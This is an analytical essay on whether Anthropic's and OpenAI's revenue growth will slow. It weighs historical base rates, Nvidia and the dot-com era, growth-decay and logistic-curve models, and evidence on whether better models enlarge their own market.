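Even if AI revenue has no low ceiling, its growth could slow long before revenue reaches $20 trillion, as usually happens with fast-growing companies. Between 1950 and 2024, no large US public company doubled its sales every year for five years, and even the most successful technology companies were mostly growing less than 50% a year by the time their sales reached $10 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI grew far faster than that until mid-2026. Their weaker results since then fit the usual pattern of slowing growth, but also resemble earlier pauses that ended within months.

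### Base rates by company size

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) calculated base rates of five-year sales growth for US public companies between 1950 and 2024, grouped by starting size in 2024 dollars. They used these rates to judge forecasts that OpenAI and the software company Oracle made in autumn 2025.

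| Starting sales | Five-year periods in the sample | Average growth per year | Forecast being judged | Companies that grew as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2–5 billion | 18,897 | 7.0% | OpenAI, $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029 (108% a year) | None |
| $8–12 billion | 4,385 | 5.7% | Oracle's cloud business, $10 billion in 2025 to $166 billion in 2030 (75% a year) | None |
| $10–15 billion | Almost 3,700 | Not given | OpenAI, $13 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2030 (73% a year) | None |

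OpenAI's first forecast is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average for companies of its size. That would be practically impossible if growth rates followed a bell curve, but Mauboussin and Callahan point out that they don't. About one company in a thousand grows 55% to 60% a year for five years, whereas a bell curve would predict almost none.

A count of zero also doesn't mean that the probability is zero. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two rules of thumb for events that have never happened in N trials, 3/N and 1/(N + 2). With 18,897 trials, these give 0.016% and 0.005%. However, the trials overlap, because the same company can appear in the sample many times. The sample has only 2,229 different companies, and using that number instead gives 0.13% and 0.04%, which are about eight times higher but still low.

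OpenAI's run rate had risen to about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, so it now needs to grow only about 1.5× a year to collect $145 billion in 2029. Mauboussin and Callahan recommend this kind of updating. They start from the base rate, then raise OpenAI's odds because of its growth in 2025 and how fast ChatGPT spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and four and a half years for Facebook, although many of those users pay nothing.

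### Five companies after $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion

The table below uses sales from the companies' annual reports. Each row starts with the first full year above the given size and shows growth in the five years after it. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

| Company and first year above the mark | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Above $1 billion** | | | | | |
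| Amazon, 1999 | 68% | 13% | 26% | 34% | 31% |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2002 | 39% | −5% | 10% | 18% | 29% |
| Google, 2003 | 118% | 92% | 73% | 56% | 31% |
| Facebook, 2010 | 88% | 37% | 55% | 58% | 44% |
| Tesla, 2013 | 59% | 27% | 73% | 68% | 83% |
| **Above $10 billion** | | | | | |
| Amazon, 2006 | 39% | 29% | 28% | 40% | 41% |
| Google, 2006 | 56% | 31% | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| Facebook, 2014 | 44% | 54% | 47% | 37% | 27% |
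| Tesla, 2017 | 83% | 15% | 28% | 71% | 51% |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2019 | −7% | 53% | 61% | 0% | 126% |
| **Above $100 billion** | | | | | |
| Amazon, 2015 | 27% | 31% | 31% | 20% | 38% |
| Google (Alphabet), 2017 | 23% | 18% | 13% | 41% | 10% |
| Facebook (Meta), 2021 | −1% | 16% | 22% | 22% | |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2025 | 65% | | | | |

Median growth was 68% in the first year after companies passed $1 billion in revenue, 44% after $10 billion and 25% after $100 billion. Growth did not always slow as companies got larger. Tesla grew faster in its fifth year above $1 billion than in its first, and Amazon grew faster in 2011 than in 2001, when its revenue was a fifteenth as large. But only two of the growth rates in the table exceed 100%, and a growth multiple of 3× is a rate of 200%.

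The Decoder reports that Epoch AI found only seven US companies in the past half century that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years. Google took ten years, while Tesla and Meta shared the record of seven years. Tesla qualifies only with some rounding, because its sales peaked at just under $98 billion in 2024 and fell in 2025. Nvidia beat the record, at six years, if one counts from its first full fiscal year above $10 billion to its first above $100 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate grew by the same amount in about 16 months.

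These five companies are famous because they kept growing, so they give too favorable a picture of what usually happens, a problem known as survivorship bias. A forecaster making the same table in 2000 might have included AOL and Yahoo. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) reduces this bias by including companies that no longer exist. According to a summary by the fund manager Chong (2022), it found that few companies, even among those that start small, grow at least 20% a year for ten years.

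Correcting for survivorship therefore makes AI growth look even more unusual. The sample leaves out private companies, even though both labs were private during their fastest growth, and this tends to exaggerate how unusual AI growth is. But private companies with billions in sales are rare, and few can have been tripling their sales.

### Why fast growth fades

Part of the explanation is statistical. A company that has just grown very fast has usually been lucky as well as good. Perhaps a rival stumbled, or a product came out at the right moment. The luck is unlikely to repeat, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. Mauboussin and colleagues give a formula for this regression toward the mean, which for growth becomes:

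expected growth = average growth + shrinkage factor × (observed growth − average growth)

The shrinkage factor is between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely results in one period match results in the next. Suppose a company grew 200% last year and similar companies grow 7% on average. The best guess for the company's growth next year is about 104% with a factor of 0.5, or about 46% with a factor of 0.2.

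People who know a company well often don't adjust their forecasts for how similar cases turned out. Mauboussin and colleagues describe an experiment in which private equity investors estimated the return on a deal they were working on and then recalled two similar past deals. They expected almost 30% from the current deal, although the past deals had returned close to 20%. Of the investors whose forecasts were higher than the past returns, more than 80% lowered their forecasts after making the comparison.

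Apart from luck, growth also slows with size because the most likely customers buy first, and a company that already sells to most of them has to find new things to sell. To estimate how quickly this slows growth, Exponential View looked for software companies that had grown as fast as OpenAI with more than $4 billion in revenue. It found none, so it used data from the investor ICONIQ on much smaller companies. Once those companies passed $50 million in revenue, their percentage growth rate tended to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubled. The low end of that range is close to the 30% that Erdil assumed for AI.

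The labs have not followed this rule so far. Their combined revenue grew about 210% in 2024 and has since doubled more than four times. If the rule had held, growth would now be between 10% and 36% a year. Even between August and October 2026, a slow period, the combined run rate grew at an annualized rate of about 140%.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, underestimated OpenAI's revenue growth by expecting it to slow. In May 2025, it estimated that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been $8 billion in March and was growing about 200% a year. It predicted $39 billion by mid-2027, which implies average growth of only about 100% a year. OpenAI passed $40 billion by August 2026, almost a year earlier than predicted.

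### Nvidia's second surge

Nvidia is the clearest exception among large companies to the usual decline in growth. Its sales rose from $27 billion in fiscal 2023 to $61 billion in fiscal 2024 and $130 billion in fiscal 2025. Growth then dropped to 65%, but by the quarter ending in October 2026 sales were again double those of a year earlier.

When Mauboussin and Callahan published their base rates in February 2026, no company starting with at least $6.5 billion in sales had grown by 73% a year for five years. Nvidia has since broken that pattern. Its quarterly sales grew by about 75% a year, from $7.1 billion in the quarter ending in October 2021 to $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026.

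Nvidia was already an established company when its growth sped up. Between fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2016, its sales grew only about 10% a year, mostly from graphics chips for video games. The same kind of chip turned out to be good for training AI models, which gave Nvidia a second, much larger market. So a company's growth rate can stop falling as the company gets bigger if its product becomes useful for something new.

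Nvidia's circumstances were unusual, though. Its largest customers were cloud companies that already had enormous profits to spend and could place orders worth billions at once. AI labs, by contrast, need hundreds of thousands of businesses to change how they work.

Nvidia grew because of the AI boom, so citing it as precedent for the growth of AI labs counts the same boom twice. Without Nvidia, the fastest growth in the table from revenue above $10 billion is Tesla's 83%, which fell to 15% a year later.

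### The internet in 2000

The best-known slowdown of a whole industry is the internet's. According to Erdil's article for Epoch AI, internet companies' worldwide revenue rose from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, and is now less than $10 trillion. Erdil counts ten doublings in the 1990s and at most two since, after inflation.

Erdil does not cite a source for the $800 billion. AOL, Amazon, Yahoo and eBay together had revenue of only about $11 billion in 2000, so the total would have to include things like network equipment, telephone lines and ordinary goods ordered online.

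Erdil's count of two doublings since 2000 is also a little low. Growth in internet revenue from $800 billion to $10 trillion is 3.6 doublings, or about 2.7 after inflation. Two is right only if revenue today is no more than about $6 trillion. Still, two or three doublings in 25 years is about a tenth of the earlier pace, so the main conclusion holds.

Revenue growth at Amazon and Cisco slowed abruptly in the early 2000s. Amazon's growth fell from 169% in 1999 to 68% in 2000 and 13% in 2001. Cisco, which sold much of the internet's equipment, grew 56% in its 2000 fiscal year and 18% in 2001, then shrank 15% in 2002. A forecaster extrapolating from the gradual slowdown of the late 1990s would not have expected such sharp drops.

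Two decades after 2000, internet revenue is still well below that year's world output of about $34 trillion, even though the internet has changed the economy a great deal and Amazon's sales have grown more than 200-fold. An extrapolation made in 2000 that doubled internet revenue every year from $800 billion would have had it passing $34 trillion before the middle of 2006.

### Which past cases are comparable

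All these base rates depend on the choice of reference class. AI labs are US companies, technology companies, sellers of a general-purpose technology and developers of software that can do some human work. Each description suggests a different set of past cases. A narrow set is more relevant but contains fewer examples, so Mauboussin and colleagues favor starting with a large set and giving more weight to the cases most like the one being forecast.

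Weighting past companies works well for a retailer, because many of the thousands to choose from are retailers. It works less well for AI, because no earlier product could do most kinds of work, so any weighting will leave that feature out.

History supports a low starting probability that AI revenue will ever rival gross world product, though later evidence can raise it. Walmart's $700 billion in annual revenue is about 0.6% of gross world product, and companies have not been getting larger relative to the economy. General Motors' sales were about 3% of US GDP in 1955, while Walmart's are a little over 2% today. The lack of a precedent doesn't rule out AI revenue growing that large, because the same reasoning would have ruled out every event that was the first of its kind, including Nvidia's growth over the past five years.

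People who expect growth to continue reply that AI labs replace their product with a better one every few months, whereas Facebook sold much the same advertising service to more and more businesses until most of them had bought it. A new AI model can do work that the previous one couldn't, which attracts new customers and gives existing ones more uses for it. If so, the successive S-curves that You and Bye describe could keep revenue growing quickly for as long as models improve.

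Frequent improvement is not enough by itself to make sales grow quickly, however. Nvidia also replaced its chips with much faster ones every year or two between 2002 and 2016, while its sales grew 10% a year. Its sales grew much faster once customers had a new use for the chips. Similarly, OpenAI's revenue stayed flat when it released GPT-6.2 in late 2026. According to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), insiders attributed this to customers not spending more than before.

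### The labs against the historical record

Until mid-2026 the labs grew so much faster than past companies that the comparison is almost meaningless. No company in Mauboussin and Callahan's sample that started with sales of $6.5 billion or more grew 73% a year for five years, which would multiply sales about 15-fold. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and rose 20-fold in 22 months, to about $130 billion. It could fall to $100 billion, stay there until the start of 2030 and still match that five-year pace. The comparison favors the labs somewhat, because it uses run rates and adds two companies together, but not by enough to change the result.

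Three signs of slowing then appeared. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November. Anthropic also told prospective investors that its run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply.

Anthropic's warning adds little to the other two. As Ehsan notes, the filing contains no forecast, so it doesn't indicate when growth will slow or by how much. Companies also have a legal incentive to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. In its 2004 prospectus, Google also told investors to expect slower growth. Its growth fell every year until 2009, but its sales still rose 35-fold between 2004 and 2017. A company growing tenfold a year is almost mathematically certain to slow down, and even after a sharp slowdown it could still be tripling each year.

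The weak quarter and the two flat months are better evidence, because they are results. But people have misread similar signs before, including in 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI had missed revenue goals because fewer new users were signing up than it had hoped. Shares in SoftBank, OpenAI's largest investor, fell nearly 10%, and Oracle's fell about 5%. Yet OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up in the fourth quarter as well, and its 14% rise in October fits that forecast so far.

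OpenAI's two flat months are stronger evidence of a slowdown if its revenue growth usually stays close to its trend. To estimate this roughly, suppose its underlying growth is now either 3× or 1.5× a year, and that the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand. Over two months, revenue would rise by 20% at the faster rate and 7% at the slower one. If actual growth over two months typically strays from the trend by 10 percentage points, and the deviations follow a bell curve, a flat result is about six times as likely at the slower rate. The probability of the slower rate is then about 85%. If growth typically strays by 20 points, a flat result is only about 1.5 times as likely at the slower rate, and the probability is about 60%.

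Nobody has measured how much these run rates normally fluctuate, but Anthropic's recent swings suggest that they are volatile. And if some of OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic, the flat months are better evidence about competition between the two companies than about demand for AI.

The company histories suggest watching for a year of growth below 50%. After passing $1 billion in sales and then having such a year, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Tesla never again doubled their sales in a year, though all four had years in which growth recovered, sometimes strongly. Nvidia was the only one of the five companies that did double its sales again. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had such a slow year yet. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was still nearly three times its level a year earlier, and Anthropic's was twelve times.

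A full year of data would separate the possibilities much better than two months can. In October 2027, the labs' combined revenue will be running at about $390 billion a year if it triples, or about $195 billion if it grows 1.5×. A holiday lull or a disappointing model release could not explain a gap that large.

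## How assumptions about slowing growth move the date

If Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue keeps tripling every year, it will grow from $130 billion to $20 trillion in 4.6 years. If its growth rate instead falls by 30% each time revenue doubles, as Erdil assumed for the AI industry, reaching $20 trillion will take about 22 years. How quickly growth slows affects the date more than any other input, and the revenue figures so far provide little evidence about it.

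### When growth slows with each doubling

Let R be revenue as a multiple of today's, so R starts at 1. Let g be today's growth rate on a logarithmic scale, which is ln(3), or about 1.10, if revenue is tripling each year. Let d be the fraction by which the growth rate falls at each doubling. By the time revenue reaches R, it has doubled log2(R) times, so its growth rate is:

growth rate = g × (1 − d)^log2(R) = g × R^(−b), where b = −log2(1 − d)

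Multiplying the growth rate by R gives the speed at which revenue rises, dR/dt = g × R^(1 − b). Solving this equation for the time revenue takes to reach a multiple M of its present level gives:

years = (M^b − 1) / (b × g)

With Erdil's d of 30%, b is 0.515. M is about 154, and 154 to the power 0.515 is about 13.35, so the formula gives 12.35 / (0.515 × 1.10), or about 22 years. As d approaches zero, the formula approaches ln(M) / g, which is the formula for constant growth.

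The delay builds up gradually. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling of revenue, the first doubling takes nine months, and each one after that takes 43% longer than the one before. The seventh takes more than six years. If the growth rate falls by 50%, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so revenue grows in a straight line. The two companies would add about $143 billion every year.

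The table starts from $130 billion and a pace of 3× a year.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $2 trillion | Years to $20 trillion | Years to $100 trillion | Yearly growth on reaching $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 200% |
| 10% | 3.1 | 6.9 | 10 | 67% |
| 15% | 3.5 | 8.8 | 15 | 40% |
| 30% | 5.5 | 22 | 52 | 9% |
| 50% | 13 | 139 | 699 | 0.7% |

Starting at 2× a year instead of 3× would lengthen every time in the table by 58%. By comparison, if the growth rate falls 30% with each doubling of revenue, reaching $20 trillion takes nearly five times as long as it would with no slowdown. If it falls 50%, reaching $20 trillion takes 30 times as long.

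A slowdown also magnifies the effect of errors in the other inputs. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, puts OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in September, which matches the company's gross figure. Starting from the gross figure moves the crossing less than two months earlier with constant growth, but 20 months earlier with a 30% fall in growth.

The formula's date depends on how much growth is assumed to slow. With the approximate Nvidia inputs behind Erdil's forecast, $160 billion growing at 2× a year, a 30% fall gives 31 years but a 15% fall gives only 13. Erdil's median of 20 years corresponds to a fall of about 23%. The formula therefore doesn't support Erdil's argument in the Epoch AI article that the exact figure of 30% isn't essential, because any allowance for a slowdown implies that remote work is decades from automation.

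The table also keeps the thresholds fixed. If the $20 trillion wage bill instead grows 6.2% a year, like US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, revenue with a 15% fall takes about 11 years to reach it instead of 9. With a 30% fall, revenue never reaches it. The ratio of revenue to the wage bill peaks at about 29% in the 2050s, because revenue growth keeps slowing toward zero while wages keep rising. A forecaster could reasonably assume that revenue growth slows toward the growth rate of the economy instead, in which case revenue reaches the wage bill after about 23 years.

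One more year of data may not be enough to tell which row of the table is right. If revenue grows 2.4× over the next year, it could be growing at a constant 2.4× per year, which would bring it to $20 trillion in under six years. Or growth could have started at 3× per year and begun to slow by 30% per doubling, in which case reaching $20 trillion would take 22 years. The two paths would be easy to tell apart after two years, when revenue would be about $750 billion on the first and about $565 billion on the second.

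### The logistic curve

In the model above, growth slows but revenue has no ceiling. The most common S-curve, the logistic curve, has one:

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y / L)

Here y is revenue in dollars, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. When revenue is 1% of the ceiling, it grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential. At half the ceiling its growth rate has halved. This is the inflection point, after which revenue adds fewer dollars each year. Starting from y0, revenue after t years is:

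y = L / (1 + (L / y0 − 1) × e^(−kt))

The next table compares two logistic curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of 100. The numbers are invented, but they resemble Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate. The first curve starts at $1.96 billion and initially grows at 4.15× a year, and the second starts at $2 billion and initially grows at 4× a year.

| Start of year | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $100 trillion |
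|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.96 billion | $2 billion |
| 2025 | $8.1 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 2026 | $33 billion | $32 billion |
| 2027 | $124 billion | $128 billion |
| 2028 | $369 billion | $509 billion |
| 2029 | $709 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| 2030 | $910 billion | $7.6 trillion |

The two curves stay within 4% of each other for the first three years, which is less than the uncertainty in the labs' reported revenue, so a forecaster at the start of 2027 could not tell which one revenue was following. Yet one curve leads to an industry about the size of today's largest technology companies, and the other to one the size of the world economy.

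*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the ceiling of a growth curve is hard to estimate from early data. The first years show clearly how fast something grows, but the ceiling has barely begun to affect that growth. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) likewise finds an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data cover only the early and middle part of the curve.

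Sandberg and colleagues also simulated 500 attempts to estimate a ceiling whose true value was 1. Each attempt used five slightly noisy data points, the last at about a quarter of the ceiling. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Both averages are close to the true value, but the researchers had also limited the estimates to between 0 and 2. Nobody can narrow down the ceiling on AI revenue nearly that much.

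Real markets can be even harder to forecast, because they may not follow a logistic curve. Sales might grow exponentially until half of all possible customers have bought the product, and only then start to slow. In that case, even perfect data from the first half would contain no information about the ceiling. Early customers may also differ from later ones. For example, programmers' enthusiasm for coding agents may be a poor guide to how much hospitals will spend on AI.

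Sandberg and colleagues find that S-curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate the ceiling. The fitted curve usually bends close to the present and levels off at about twice the current value. For the two labs, that would mean a ceiling of around $260 billion. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted 14 million COVID-19 infections in total, but the real count passed ten times that within about a year. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth starts to slow while nearly all of the market is still untapped.

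*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The curve's inflection point was in June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. The curve matched the measured lengths much more closely than METR's exponential did, but the comparison favored it because the paper fitted the S-curve to minimize errors in hours, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the hours.

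A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this fit implied that task lengths would level off at a few hours. In November 2026 METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Ge and colleagues had not offered their curve as a firm forecast. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and they said that data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. The error in their S-curve illustrates how hard it is to choose between the two from data alone.

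### Testing whether growth has changed

Checking whether growth has already slowed is easier than predicting where it will stop. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's revenue for a slowdown by comparing a model with a constant growth rate to one in which the rate changes once, at a date estimated from the data. It found one growth rate up to the end of 2023 and a slower one afterward.

The second model always fits at least as well, because it can copy the first by using the same rate twice. To make the comparison fair, Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which penalizes complexity:

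BIC = p × ln(n) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

Here p is the number of quantities to estimate, n is the number of data points, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the model. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. A second growth rate and a date for the change add two quantities, so with 20 data points, the data must be more than 20 times as probable under the more complex model for it to have the lower BIC.

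OpenAI's revenue passed this test, with clearly distinct growth rates before and after the change. The 90% interval was 9.5× to 20× a year for the earlier rate and 3.0× to 3.4× for the later one. The second interval is narrow, but it accounts only for statistical noise, not for errors in press reports of OpenAI's revenue or the chance that growth will change again.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on Anthropic before the 2026 surge. A single growth rate of 10× a year fit well, but a model in which growth slowed to 7× a year after July 2025 fit somewhat better, by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. Someone who had considered the two models equally likely before the test would then have been 88% confident that growth had slowed.

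Anthropic's growth then sped up. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of October 2026, it would have reached about $46 billion at the slower growth rate and $61 billion at the faster one, but it was actually $81 billion. The test may well have been right about 2025, since Anthropic's quarterly growth fell late that year. But such a test can only detect changes that have already happened, and the new rate may not last any longer than the old one.

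The two-rate model also assumes that growth changes suddenly. If Anthropic's growth rate fell a little with each doubling, fitting the model would still produce a break somewhere in the middle, and a forecaster who extended the second rate would miss the rest of the slowdown.

### Growth faster than exponential

From 2024 to August 2026, growth sped up as revenue rose. The annual pace that You and Bye report went from 3.1× to 4.7× and then to 7.5×. The logarithmic growth rate increased by about 16% with each doubling of revenue.

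The decay formula can handle accelerating growth if d is negative. If growth starts at 3× a year and its rate rises by 15% with each doubling, revenue would go from $130 billion to $20 trillion in 2.9 years instead of 4.6. It would also become infinite after 4.5 years, because the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Something must stop this growth well before then, so a forecaster can use the formula only for the early years.

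One reason to expect accelerating growth is a feedback loop that You and Bye describe, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI better still. But if each round of the loop multiplies revenue by the same factor and takes the same time, revenue grows exponentially at a constant rate. The growth rate rises only if the rounds get shorter or multiply revenue by more, for instance because AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

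Erdil thinks the most important feedback loop is the one in which people reinvest AI's output in chip production and other capital. Erdil expects this loop to start only after AI has automated much of the economy, so it would have little effect on when revenue reaches $20 trillion. A software-only singularity could make growth accelerate sooner.

Coding agents may instead have caused a single burst of sales. The figures since August fit this explanation better, because combined revenue growth slowed to about 2.4× a year. But those figures cover only about three months, and the evidence for acceleration was only three growth rates.

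### Does a trend need a cause?

None of these curves includes the causes of revenue growth, so all of them are open to the objection that the trend will end when those causes do.

Critics can also point to trends that contradict each other. If the two labs' revenue triples every year for ten years, it will reach about $7,700 trillion. If the world economy grows 5% a year over the same period, it will reach about $180 trillion. Both trends have years of data behind them (the second has far more), but they cannot both continue. To decide which one will end, a forecaster has to know what drives them, and could then base the forecast on that knowledge instead of extrapolating a trend.

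In his 2026 post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually but denies that this helps anyone predict when. He gives examples of forecasters who repeatedly predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations did this with falling birth rates, and energy forecasters did it with solar power installations. Alexander agrees that the best way to forecast a process is to understand it. For a process that nobody understands well, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has.

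A simple version of the rule gives probabilities. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is:

chance = T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, about seven years before the post. That gives a 7/9 chance that the era lasts at least two more years and a 22% chance that it ends sooner.

The rule's estimate for revenue depends heavily on when the trend began. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has at least tripled every year since ChatGPT came out four years ago. The rule therefore gives a 47% chance (4 / 8.6) of another 4.6 years of tripling, enough to reach $20 trillion. If the relevant trend is the boom in coding agents, which is about a year old, the chance is 18%. Counting from 2019 gives 60%.

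Even 47% is probably too high. The rule assumes that people notice a trend at a random point in its life, but forecasters started paying attention to AI revenue because it was growing exceptionally fast. Growth like that tends to fade, and no large company has ever kept it up for nearly so long. The rule also doesn't predict what happens after the trend ends. Revenue that slowed to 2× a year would still reach $20 trillion within a few more years, whereas a crash might delay that milestone for decades.

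Specific knowledge should override the default. Someone who has driven 100 meters toward a wall that is now 10 meters away has no reason to expect another 100 meters of driving. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project extrapolates capabilities instead of revenue for a similar reason. It prefers to predict the causes of revenue trends because the trends themselves change so often.

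Knowing the causes of growth doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Anthropic and OpenAI know more about their customers, prices and future models than any outsider, and both expected their growth to slow in 2026, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2×, but its run rate had risen roughly 2.4× by November. Anthropic projected 4× or less, but its run rate had risen 9× by the end of October.

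## Whether better AI keeps enlarging its own market

People who expect AI revenue to keep growing quickly argue that AI companies won't run out of new customers the way dishwasher makers do once most homes have a dishwasher. They say a better model can do work that nobody would have paid an earlier model to do. On this view, the market grows each time the models improve, and nothing limits it until AI companies' revenue is close to the total paid in wages. The record since 2022 partly supports this argument, but it also shows that a lab can stop growing within weeks if customers dislike its latest model.

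### How new markets would add up

An employer gains by giving a task to AI if:

chance of success × value of the finished task > AI fee + cost of checking the work

A modest improvement in AI can open up a whole market at once. Suppose fixing a software bug is worth $200, and each attempt costs $5 for the AI and $45 for a programmer's time to check the result. The AI is then worth using only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If its success rate rises from 20% to 40%, its developer goes from earning nothing on these bugs to being able to charge for every one.

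Customers still take time to adopt the new model, so revenue from each new kind of work follows its own S-curve. Total revenue is the sum of these curves:

revenue = L₁ × S(t − t₁) + L₂ × S(t − t₂) + …

Each L is the most that AI companies can earn from one kind of work, each numbered t is the date when AI becomes good enough to do that work, and S rises from 0 to 1 as customers adopt AI for it.

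For revenue to keep growing exponentially, each new market has to be bigger than the last. If AI opened a new $100 billion market every year, Anthropic and OpenAI would need about 200 years to get from $130 billion in revenue to $20 trillion. To keep tripling their revenue every year, they would have to add $260 billion in the first year, $780 billion in the second, $2.3 trillion in the third and $7 trillion in the fourth. For comparison, the 191 technology companies in a broad index of US shares had total sales of $2.4 trillion last year, according to Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*.

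Software budgets could supply only the first part of this growth. Fried (2026), *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, cites an analyst who puts business software spending outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year. If the two labs' revenue kept tripling, it would pass that amount around the start of 2029. Further growth would have to come mostly from money that employers now spend on staff. You and Bye suggest the next big markets could open when AI can carry out large projects or automate office work well beyond programming. They do not settle how many such steps remain.

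### Progress and diffusion in the two surges

AI revenue can grow because models improve, which You and Bye call progress, or because more people adopt them, which they call diffusion. Diffusion slows sharply after a few years, while progress can raise revenue for as long as it continues. Both seem to have contributed to each of the two surges in AI revenue so far.

OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, and its revenue reached an annual pace of $1 billion the following year. Yet ChatGPT was not much more capable than the models developers could already pay to use, and OpenAI built it on a model that had finished training in early 2022. Its main advantage was that anyone could use it for free by typing into a chat window. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a real advance and gave people a better reason to pay. OpenAI's revenue growth then slowed from almost 14× a year to about 3×, even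 though it kept releasing better models. Much of the first surge was therefore probably diffusion, the spread of existing capabilities to more users.

The surge in coding agent revenue is better evidence that AI progress enlarges the market, because the product already existed when growth sped up. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The investment firm inter.capital estimates its annualized revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November, between those two dates. Anthropic's total revenue grew 48% in the fourth quarter of 2025, 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and 144% in the second.

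Growth was fastest four to seven months after Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that diffusion mattered here too. Programmers had to hear about the new model and try it, and many then needed their employers to approve the spending.

The two labs' combined revenue also tripled in 2024, when no single advance had an effect like ChatGPT's. Many small improvements could have opened many small markets, or people could still have been adopting ChatGPT, and total revenue is not enough to tell which.

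### Following the same customers

A researcher could separate progress from diffusion by following customers who had used a lab's models for at least a year and had a stable number of users. Suppose their spending grew 5% a month before a new model came out and 15% a month afterward. If spending by similar customers who kept the old model still grew 5% a month, the new model would probably explain the other 10 percentage points. The researcher could also check whether customers spent the extra money on tasks the old model usually failed.

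The labs have records that would allow this kind of study. The closest published measure is net revenue retention, which is what a group of existing customers pays now as a percentage of what the same group paid a year earlier. Sacra reports that Anthropic's was about 900%, so those customers were paying roughly nine times what they paid a year earlier. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold over the year. If the two measures cover the same customers and period, around three quarters of its revenue comes from customers it had a year ago.

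That rules out the simplest diffusion explanation, in which revenue grows because new customers sign up. But AI can also spread within a customer. A bank that gives Claude to 10 programmers one year and 1,000 the next still counts as one customer. So does the coding company Cursor, which pays Anthropic more when more programmers subscribe to Cursor. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few such cases could greatly affect the retention figure.

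Large companies could still spend much more on AI. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Even 30 times as much would be less than 3% of their expenses. Revenue could therefore grow a great deal through diffusion alone, provided these companies find enough useful work for today's models.

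### The markets that companies claim

A company about to sell shares often estimates its addressable market, the total spending its product could in principle capture. In August 2026, Dina reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. SpaceX had claimed $28.5 trillion before its own share sale.

The usual method is to multiply a very large quantity by a price. In 2019, Uber estimated that people in 175 countries traveled 11.9 trillion miles a year by car and public transport, and it valued this travel at $5.7 trillion, or about 48 cents a mile. The estimate included trips such as school runs and bus commutes, whether or not people would ever take an Uber instead.

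AI companies can enlarge their market by capturing money now spent on wages. The investor Alex Brunicki told Fortune (2026) that if Claude replaces a programmer's work from start to finish, its addressable market is essentially the labor market for that work.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, which was more than the press had expected the company to claim. Anthropic's note on its method defines this value as "global knowledge workers' wages." Companies usually narrow such a figure to the customers they can serve, and then to the sales they can realistically win, but Anthropic gave only the $40 trillion figure.

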